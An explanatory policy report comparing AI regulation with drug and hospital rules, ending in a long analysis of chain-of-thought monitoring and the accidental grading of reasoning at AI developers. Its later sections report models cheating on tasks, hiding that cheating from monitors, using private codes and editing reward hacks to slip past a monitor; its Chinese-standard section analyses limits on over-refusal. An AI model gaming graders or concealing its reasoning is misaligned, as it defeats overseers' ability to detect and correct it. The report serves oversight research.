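In August 2002 the FDA began a two-year reform of its manufacturing rules. It directed inspections and reviews towards the riskiest processes. In 2003 it narrowed its reading of a rule on electronic records, after complaints that the rule was discouraging new technology. In September 2004 the agency issued guidance that encouraged manufacturers to measure quality during production, and acknowledged that uncertainty about how it would react had held them back.

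International guidelines soon afterwards added the concept of a design space. This is a range of conditions, such as temperatures and mixing speeds, within which the manufacturer has shown that the drug keeps its quality. Once the regulator approves the range, the manufacturer can change conditions within it without asking again. It works like an equivalence clause that the regulator has agreed to in advance.

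The results came slowly. In 2015 the FDA approved Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug from Vertex, with a continuous production line, in which ingredients go in at one end and tablets come out at the other. In 2016, more than a decade after the reform, it let Johnson & Johnson's Janssen switch the HIV drug Prezista from batch to continuous production, the first such switch for an existing drug. Companies had little reason to improve their methods even when allowed to, because they had already paid for their old factories and manufacturing is a small part of the price of a patented drug. Quality failures also continued after the reform and contributed to severe shortages of injectable drugs around 2011.

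California's SB 53 lets a large developer change its safety framework without waiting for permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. However, this makes weakening a framework as easy as improving it. The FDA sorts changes to an approved process by risk: major ones wait for approval, moderate ones generally need 30 days' notice, and minor ones go into an annual report. An AI regulator could require approval before a developer removes a safeguard, but require only notice when the developer replaces a filter with one that does better on an agreed test.

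### China's limits on data and refusals

GB/T 45654-2025, the Chinese standard that requires data screening, combines fixed numbers with a free choice of method. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation of the final text as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a supplier or a public dataset, the developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer checks a second sample against the same limit, then must filter all the training data by keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other means. An appendix on assessment adds a check of the result, in which people review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% should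 be acceptable. Automatic checks cover at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

The standard lets developers choose their filter but sets a fixed limit on the share of bad content in a source, which can put developers with good filters at a disadvantage. Suppose 6% of a forum's 10 million posts are unacceptable. A developer with an excellent filter could remove nearly all of the bad posts and keep about 9.4 million good ones, but the standard bars the whole forum. Another developer can use a source with 4% bad posts, even with a much cruder filter. An equivalence clause would solve this by admitting any source whose data pass the 4,000-item check after cleaning. The appendix also requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and this requirement could easily remain in force after keyword lists stop being useful.

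The main text requires at least 90% of the finished model's sampled answers to be free of the listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". Under the assessment appendix, testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse and at least 300 from a bank that it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

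The appendix is marked "for Reference", so its 95% and 5% limits have a weaker status than the 90% in the main text. The whole standard is only recommended, but it supports the official registration of AI services, which gives companies a practical reason to meet all the numbers. Setting both a minimum and a maximum for refusals is also good drafting.

A sample of 300 is rather small for a 5% limit. The model passes with 15 or fewer mistaken refusals, so if its true over-refusal rate is p, its chance of passing is

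P = Σ C(300, k) p^k (1 − p)^(300−k), for k from 0 to 15

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 300. With p = 5%, the chance is about 57%. With p = 8%, it is about 3%. The test therefore catches a clearly overcautious model but is close to a coin toss for one exactly at the limit. A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true rate of about 3.4%. More questions would help with the cases in between. A model with a true rate of 6% passes 28% of the time with 300 questions and about 1% of the time with 3,000.

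The choice of questions matters at least as much as their number. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. It doesn't have to cover virology or computer security, where over-refusal tends to be worst.

The standard also defines harm very differently from Western frontier AI laws. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and separatism, but also the promotion of terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No item names biological weapons,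 hacking or loss of control over a model.

The ceiling on refusals means a model must answer questions about China's political system, but its answers must not damage the national image. The model can't stay silent and can't say much that is critical, so the two limits together reward officially acceptable answers. Such a model scores as helpful on the test because it rarely refuses, whether or not its answers are true.

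In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies face "cutthroat competition" and release new models so quickly. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) also finds it unclear how far companies will follow the guidelines. Neither document includes data on compliance. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, which suggests that large companies considered it acceptable.

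### The EU code of practice

The EU code leaves methods more open than the Chinese standard does, but its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, sets some fixed requirements. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also write a safety framework and a report on each model. They must send the first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, and keep key documents for at least ten years.

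None of these items is likely to hinder a better training method. For technical work, the code mostly refers to the state of the art. Evaluations, for example, must be at least state of the art, which the code treats as a higher bar than ordinary best practice. Like "current" in the name of the GMP rules, the phrase requires different things as methods improve, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027, without any amendment to the text.

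A signatory may replace most of the security measures listed in the chapter with alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The chapter's introduction adds that if a developer achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, others should recognise this as an advance in the state of the art. A company can also decline to sign, but the AI Act then requires it to show the European Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

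The Commission suggests that companies that don't sign the code compare their own measures with it and explain the gaps, and it warns them to expect more requests for information. A company with a large legal department can handle the extra work, but a smaller one may sign simply because signing is easier.

The bigger uncertainty is who decides what the state of the art is. In canning, an outside expert can recalculate F from the temperature record. In AI, the best evaluation method may be known only to the company that invented it, and competent experts might disagree about whether a rival method is as good. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to settle such disputes. Until it does, a cautious developer may copy whatever the largest signatories do, and the flexibility in the text would then have little effect.

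### Compute thresholds and the case for precise rules

The training compute threshold is the clearest example in AI of a precise number that new methods have made outdated. Lawmakers wanted to cover dangerous models but couldn't define danger before anyone had tested the model, so they used the amount of computation as a proxy. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

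DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows the difficulty. Training takes roughly 6 calculations per active weight for each token. The model uses 37 billion weights at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or about a third of the EU threshold. A comparatively small amount of further training turned it into R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on maths and programming tests in January 2025. OpenAI's own o1-mini had raised the same problem for California's vetoed SB 1047. Both models gained much of their ability from reasoning at length before answering, and that computation takes place after training, when the threshold no longer counts it.

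Better training methods have a similar effect. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that would once have needed 10^26 calculations needs about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. A fixed threshold then misses models as capable as those it was written to cover. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and budgets grow, so the same threshold also starts to cover models well behind the frontier.

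Legislators have added ways to correct the threshold. The European Commission can change it or designate a model below it as carrying systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't carry that risk. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. In their 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on rules that cover the whole company, but they keep a smaller role for rules about particular models.

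Even so, a compute threshold is easier to apply than a better-aimed rule would be. Developers can work out before training starts whether the law will apply to them, and an inspector can check the answer against the number of chips and the hours they ran. If the law applied to "models with dangerous capabilities" instead, a developer would have to run the required evaluations to find out whether the law covered its model, and a company that preferred not to know could skip them.

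Schuett and colleagues make a broader case for starting mostly with principles, with close oversight by regulators and outside experts, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation depends on seven stated assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

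Close oversight is the hardest requirement to satisfy. A principle such as "models should be safe and secure" has little force if the regulator lacks the staff to challenge a company's reading of it. Then a slightly outdated rule may protect people better than a principle that each company interprets for itself. Inconsistent interpretation also harms firms that want to comply, as the complaints about meat inspectors showed.

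Regulation of older industries has sometimes moved from detailed rules toward principles, the opposite of the direction Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI. They note that US nuclear regulation became more principle-based over time, and food regulators have dropped detailed rules for pork and thermometers. The two paths are compatible because the knowledge needed to write a good detailed rule often lets regulators judge the alternatives too. Once researchers had measured how fast spores die, the FDA could recognise three minutes at 121.1°C as adequate and a faster process as equivalent.

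For AI, this favours precise rules now for things people already know how to check, such as incident deadlines, record-keeping and limits on a cluster's outgoing connections. A rule requiring a data filter could include an equivalence clause, a published test that alternatives must pass and a deadline for the regulator's reply. The clause should also let every developer use an accepted alternative, so that a small developer doesn't have to repeat a proof that a large one has already paid for. Trade secrets will limit what the regulator can publish, but it could at least publish the test results and a general description of the method.

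## Keeping a required measure informative once it is enforced

A published test lets developers show that a new method works, but once a penalty or a release date depends on the score, people find ways to raise it, some of which don't make anything safer. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on this problem, because they record deaths and complications as well as compliance.

### How pressure changes a measure

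In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. If the employer rewards the measured tasks, workers take time away from the rest. For example, suppose a developer's safety team has 50 hours a week to divide between a required test (a hours) and an open-ended search for problems that nobody has thought of yet (b hours). Each kind of work finds the obvious faults first, so extra hours find fewer and fewer:

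faults found = √a + √b

With 25 hours on the required test and 25 on the search, the team finds 5 + 5 = 10 faults. When the regulator starts grading companies on the required test alone, the team moves to 49 hours on the test and 1 on the search, and finds 7 + 1 = 8. The team finds 40% more faults with the required test but 20% fewer in total.

Nobody in this example has cheated, and the reported figure is accurate. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers should sometimes reward the measurable task less, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

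A measure can also lose its meaning, as described by Goodhart's law. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests was an extreme case. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are safe and 50 are dangerous, and that 45 of the safe ones and 10 of the dangerous ones pass a test. Of the 55 models that pass, 82% are safe. Developers then train their models on similar questions, and 48 safe and 40 dangerous models pass. The pass rate has risen from 55% to 88%, but only 55% of the models that pass are now safe, barely more than the 50% of all models that are safe.

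The safety team's test still works, so the regulator should reduce the pressure or start measuring the neglected search, but the test in the second example needs replacing.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

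The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, but this figure was a poor guide to which hospitals improved. At one hospital it hardly changed (94.1% to 94.2%), while complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patients received all six steps before or after, but the hospital became much better at several of them and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The checklist may work partly by getting the team to talk to each other, which the six steps mostly don't measure. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, which Haynes and colleagues couldn't rule out because they had no control group.

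Ontario's health ministry then made hospitals report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted one, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Reported compliance across the province never fell below 98% after June 2010.

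The hospitals' own staff reported those compliance figures. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted them in an accompanying editorial, which The Hospitalist covers in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Only patients whose teams completed it were much less likely to die than before. But this comparison probably exaggerates the checklist's effect, because a team rushing to save a dying patient has less time to complete it.

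Urbach and colleagues found no advantage for hospitals that adopted the checklist early over those that waited for the reporting deadline. If compulsion had turned a useful checklist into box-ticking, the early adopters should have done better. The checklist may instead do less in ordinary hospitals than it did in the 2009 study. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't rule out a modest benefit.

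The Ontario study had no control group either, and it relied on administrative records, which can miss complications. Canadian supporters of the checklist, including two who had worked on the 2009 study, objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in a reply published by Longwoods.

### Antibiotics within four hours

US hospitals had to report the share of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Prompt treatment seemed sensible to measure because pneumonia can kill quickly. Doctors may need hours to tell pneumonia from heart failure, since patients with either can arrive with a cough or shortness of breath. The measure counted a late dose for a pneumonia patient as a failure but did not count an unnecessary dose for a patient with heart failure.

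O'Reilly (2008) describes a study at one hospital, where doctors were 39% more likely to misdiagnose patients as having pneumonia under the four-hour measure. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician, wrote on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog that thousands of patients had received antibiotics for what turned out to be heart failure, blood clots in the lungs or other conditions that antibiotics don't treat.

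National data are less alarming. Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder (2009), in *Reporting hospitals' antibiotic timing in pneumonia*, examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia about as often after nationwide public reporting began in 2004 as before. But the data end soon after reporting began, and they don't show how many of the diagnoses were right.

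The authorities extended the limit to six hours and eventually withdrew the measure. *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008) attributes the extension to criticism that the old limit pushed doctors to treat before they were sure of the diagnosis. The new limit gave doctors more time, but there was little evidence for any specific limit, according to *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria*. Treating the wrong patients still did not lower a hospital's score on the measure.

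### Sepsis protocols in New York

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2013, after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of it, New York State made every hospital adopt protocols for recognising and treating it. *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals* explains that hospitals also had to report their death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were. The state publicly identified hospitals that did better or worse than expected.

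*Association Between State Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In hospital Mortality* (Kahn, 2019) compared about a million sepsis patients across New York, which requires hospitals to follow sepsis protocols, and four states without such rules. The four states were Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *New York's sepsis protocols lower death rates, according to JAMA study*. Two and a half years after the rules took effect, New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected from the other states.

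This is the best of the hospital comparisons because it has a control group, but its estimate of 3.2 points depends heavily on statistical adjustments. ContagionLive's *New York State Sepsis Regulations Cut Mortality Rates* reports that, before adjustment, the death rate fell by 4.3 points to 22% in New York and by 2.9 points to 19.1% elsewhere, a difference of only 1.4 points. New York also started with a higher death rate, which left more room for improvement, and Kahn is unsure whether other states would see the same benefit.

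The rules may also have changed which patients hospitals recorded as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients and 26 die. Better screening then finds 15 more patients with milder cases, 1 of whom dies. The death rate falls from 26% to 27/115, or 23.5%, although the hospital has saved no additional lives. Adjusting for severity should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all. A hospital can also lower its death rate by transferring patients who then die elsewhere.

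A federal measure introduced in late 2015 had a more disappointing result. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* followed 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. Doctors immediately ordered more tests for lactate, which helps to show how severe sepsis is, but the share of patients who died in hospital or left for hospice care did not improve. Including hospice patients closes one of the loopholes in New York's figures, so the two results may differ partly because the researchers counted deaths differently.

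If New York's rules did work better, one likely reason is that the state published death rates alongside compliance, so a hospital that filled in the forms but lost more patients would look bad. New York's compliance figures were also believable. *Decoding Sepsis* cites data from 183 New York hospitals, where the share of patients who received all the steps due in the first three hours rose from 53.4% to 64.7%. A regulator can use figures like these to find the hospitals that need help, but couldn't use Ontario's to tell good hospitals from bad ones, because nearly every hospital there reported 98% or more. These explanations are guesses, because the rules covered different treatments in different years and nobody randomly assigned hospitals to them.

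### Why developers shouldn't grade the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the clearest case in AI of a measure that can become less informative under pressure. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to tell what the model is doing and why. The reader is usually another language model, called a monitor, which flags suspicious passages such as a plan to cheat on a programming task.

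Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why monitoring works. On hard tasks, current models have to write down intermediate results because they can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing the next piece of text. On easier tasks they don't need to, but often do anyway. Monitors are therefore more dependable at catching harmful plans that take a lot of reasoning than simple misbehaviour.

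In ordinary RL, only the final answer earns a reward. Reasoning that helps produce a high-scoring answer becomes more common, whether or not it looks good, so a plan to cheat may appear in plain words. If the developer also scores the reasoning, a model can score higher either by cheating less or by no longer mentioning the cheating. A grader that sees only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

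Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts, and its chain of thought reveals the cheating in 18 of them. After the developer starts penalising such statements, the model cheats in 10 of 100 attempts, and its chain of thought reveals only 1. A monitor that reads the chain of thought now finds 94% fewer cases, but cheating has fallen by only half and the number of hidden cases has risen from 2 to 9. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI therefore advises developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

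The control forbids developers from grading a model's reasoning during training, and it sets no standard for the text. If a regulator required reasoning that was clear, honest and free of bad intentions, the obvious way for a developer to comply would be to train the model to write that way, which would make the reasoning unreliable. Inspectors can also look for a forbidden reward in the training code, although developers sometimes break the ban by accident.

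A developer could obey the ban completely and still end up with a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding polished answers may also change the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Long RL runs may lead a model away from readable language, and some new designs reason in internal numbers instead of text.

### What the ban costs

Losing a way to make the reasoning polite matters little because, as OpenAI points out, a separate model can write a clean summary for users. Length is a bigger problem, since every token takes computing time and developers would like to reward models for reasoning briefly.

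In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights, to give shorter responses, and then trained it again to recover the monitorability it had lost. A language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. The table covers GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (a broad exam) and AIME (a mathematics competition).

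| Test | Version | Median reasoning (tokens) | Monitorability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Original | 881 | 3.794 | 50.4% |
| | Shortened | 261 | 3.480 | 44.3% |
| | Retrained | 384 | 3.657 | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Original | 258 | 3.958 | 78.6% |
| | Shortened | 89 | 3.872 | 75.5% |
| | Retrained | 119 | 3.908 | 76.7% |
| AIME | Original | 2,646 | 3.869 | 77.9% |
| | Shortened | 1,255 | 3.628 | 58.8% |
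| | Retrained | 1,637 | 3.685 | 64.2% |

On GPQA, the original model used 3.4 times as many tokens as the model with shortened reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much computing a ban on length penalties could add. But the longer reasoning also scored 19 points higher on AIME. A company that shortened reasoning more carefully would probably lose less accuracy, so the real cost of keeping long reasoning could range from a small computing bill to a large one.

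Retraining recovered much of the loss on GPQA:

monitorability recovered = (3.657 − 3.480) / (3.794 − 3.480) ≈ 56%

token savings kept = (881 − 384) / (881 − 261) ≈ 80%

The method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's answer. For each question, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and answer. The reward for a pair is

r = log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(answer | reasoning) over all the pairs)

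divided by the length of the answer. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about which answer was coming.

A model could also earn this reward with a private code, in which innocent phrases stand for harmful actions. The researchers discourage this by penalising changes in the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning. They don't use a monitor in training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

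Shortening had lowered the score by only 0.31 on a four-point scale, so the 56% is a share of a small loss. The score doesn't measure how many harmful plans a monitor would catch, and longer reasoning can more easily look complete. The model recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, which may be fairer tests because the training questions came from GPQA's main set, and that set normally includes the 198 questions in the GPQA test. A separate comparison in the paper gives the retrained model a GPQA score of only 3.465, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers damaged the models deliberately, and they haven't shown that the method repairs problems that arise naturally in stronger models or that the repair lasts through further training.

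The experiment also shows that the ban is hard to draft. The length penalty applied to the whole response, and no grader read the reasoning, so a ban on grading the reasoning's content would have allowed the penalty even though it reduced monitorability. A ban on all training of the chain of thought would have prevented that harm, but it would also have prohibited the training used to repair it. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form could block better safety methods. A regulator could forbid rewards based on the content of the reasoning, require developers to measure monitorability before and after any length penalty, and allow other methods that pass an independent test.

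Such measurements matter because monitorability can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI reported a decline for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. A decline might come from longer RL, shorter reasoning, or a more capable model that needs to write down less, and a ban on grading prevents none of these.

Monitorability is also harder to measure when misbehaviour is rare. Anwar and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes promised to keep working after a conversation ended, although it couldn't. Each estimate of how well a monitor could predict these promises used only two to five examples. If a monitor catches 4 cases out of 5, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

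### Designing measures that survive enforcement

Developers should not use the regulator's test to train a model or to choose between versions of it. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions, whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and submits the one with the best score. That score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might return to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training. This is sensible, but the developer should then measure the chosen version again with a fresh test.

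Regulators can also change the questions regularly. If a model has memorised half of a question bank and can answer 70% of new questions, it will score 85% on the whole bank and 70% on a new one, and the 15-point gap reveals the memorisation. A difference in difficulty between the old and new questions may also create or hide a gap, so the regulator should try both sets on a model that has seen neither.

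Some measures need a second one that gets worse when the first is pushed too far. Hospitals could have reported how quickly they treated patients with pneumonia, along with how many patients received antibiotics for pneumonia they didn't have. China does this for chatbots by limiting both harmful answers and mistaken refusals.

Anwar and colleagues' other experiments show that a regulator who looks only at the share of cheating a monitor catches could prefer the worse model. The researchers took a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding it from a monitor, and retrained it with and without the penalty against private codes. The monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining cheating without the penalty and 37.4% with it. But without the penalty, the monitor also raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest attempts, compared with 3.9% with it, and the model solved only 20.7%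 of the tasks properly, compared with 48.6%.

Weaker incentives can help too. Wachter suggests rating hospitals in bands, so that one with 85% compliance might get the same rating as one with 100%. Doctors could then wait for a diagnosis in doubtful cases without lowering the hospital's rating. A band for a required AI test would leave a safety team some time for the open-ended search. Wachter also recommends involving the people who will use a measure in its design, and planning to reassess it later.

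Finally, regulators should check results that don't count toward the developer's compliance. For a chain-of-thought monitor, they could collect incidents discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints or security logs, and check whether the monitor had flagged them. There may be only a few such incidents each year, and the developer may know about some that regulators don't. But if the monitor missed most of the known ones, regulators should stop relying on its score until someone finds out why.

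## Checking that the required process was followed

A ban on grading the chain of thought only works if someone can check whether developers obey it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to their scoring systems. The mistakes affected several models before anyone noticed, even though both companies had full access to their own code and logs and could see much more than an outside inspector would have.

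The table lists the main ways of checking, roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Use so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's records | What the company planned, approved and logged | False entries and unnoticed mistakes | Routine | Staff time, storage |
| Automated scans | Whether a known type of breach occurred in a training run | Breaches nobody thought to look for | Some developers scan their own runs | Weeks of engineering, some computing |
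| Staff reports | Deliberate breaches and ignored warnings | Mistakes the staff haven't noticed | Legal protection in a few places | Risk to the employee, leaks |
| Outside auditors | Whether the company did what it promised | Anything outside the agreed scope | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | Fees, delay, some exposed secrets |
| Embedded evaluators | How the rules work in practice, including before release | Areas the company keeps closed | Pilots since October 2026 | Many exposed secrets |
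| Hardware or cryptographic proof | That a computer ran a particular program on particular data | Whether the program was right | Mostly research | From about 1% extra computing to far more than the training itself |

### The developer's own records

Every other check relies on records of the code, data, tests and approvals behind a model. These records take little effort to keep, and an inspector can use them to see, for example, whether a required test ran before the release date. But they contain only what the company knew and chose to write down.

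A company can be wrong about its own training. In the summer of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was reviewing Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to sabotage anything important. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. METR couldn't have discovered a problem with this claim itself, but when it asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

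Companies sometimes lie about whether they followed a required process. Drug makers have to store samples of each medicine and test them at fixed intervals to show that it stays good until its expiry date. Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, told the FDA that it had done some of these tests months apart when it had done them on the same day or within a few days of each other. The FDA needed an insider to learn that the dates were false. Dinesh Thakur, a manager who had compiled evidence of false data inside the company, contacted the agency in 2005. Eight years later, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

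AI developers could make backdating harder with little effort. A program can reduce a day's training logs to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the logs. If the developer sends the hash to a regulator every evening, nobody can rewrite last month's logs without creating a mismatch that the regulator can detect. The hash reveals nothing about the training. Daily hashes would have stopped Ranbaxy from inventing an old test date, but not from recording a false result on the correct date.

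### Scanning training runs for breaches

In RL, a developer trains a model in many environments, each combining a type of task with code that scores the attempts. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given this scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL attempts. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

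In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, counts this as one of three incidents. The second involved Opus 4, where Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning at all. The third was an earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of attempts but mostly near the end of training. Redwood speculates that the incidents happened because many groups were writing environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

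OpenAI found its own breaches by building a system that detects training on the chain of thought and running it on past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the system found graders with access to the chain of thought in the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

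An inspector could also find such errors by opening a random sample of attempts and reading exactly what the scoring code received. If a share f of attempts is affected, the sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

| Breach | Share of attempts | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | at least 30,000 |

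Redwood Research similarly estimates that reading 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error, if the reader knew what to look for. It thinks noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and setting up a fairly reliable check on new environments a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses about Anthropic's systems, but even ten times as much work would cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model.

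A human reader can't detect the smallest breach, so a program has to check for it. Redwood suggests replacing the chain of thought in a sample of attempts, keeping everything else the same, and scoring them again. If the scores change by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is using the reasoning. This requires one or more extra rounds of scoring per attempt and no further training. It would also catch a leak that a search of the code missed, such as reasoning that ended up in a file of results.

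Scans are less dependable when the breach is harder to define. Anthropic reviews its environments before training and monitors attempts during training. It tested a key part of that monitoring on known reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, and the monitoring caught about 90% of them. One that it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. In another test, Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits to each hack that had been caught. About 40% of those hacks then fell below the level that Anthropic treats as severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

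### What the accidents did to the models

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but that it may plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. Its most relevant test replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Accuracy didn't fall, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. But the test covered only mathematics, and it couldn't detect an intention that the model left out of its written reasoning altogether.

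OpenAI did more to measure the damage. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no measurable difference in the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got about the same score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran several experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the amounts of training it tried weren't enough to change the properties it examined.

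Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. It judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. The rest comes from effects too small or too specific for the tests. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out a grader that the reasoning swayed 1% of the time. If the RL run covered ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the pressure would have fallen on up to

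1% × 1.5% × 10^13 = 1.5 billion tokens

and almost no published research on how quickly grading damages monitorability has used that much RL.

Redwood also describes a model that mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward each time. That is only 15 in a million attempts overall (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times too high). The model might still learn to stop mentioning it without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to suppress something of this kind.

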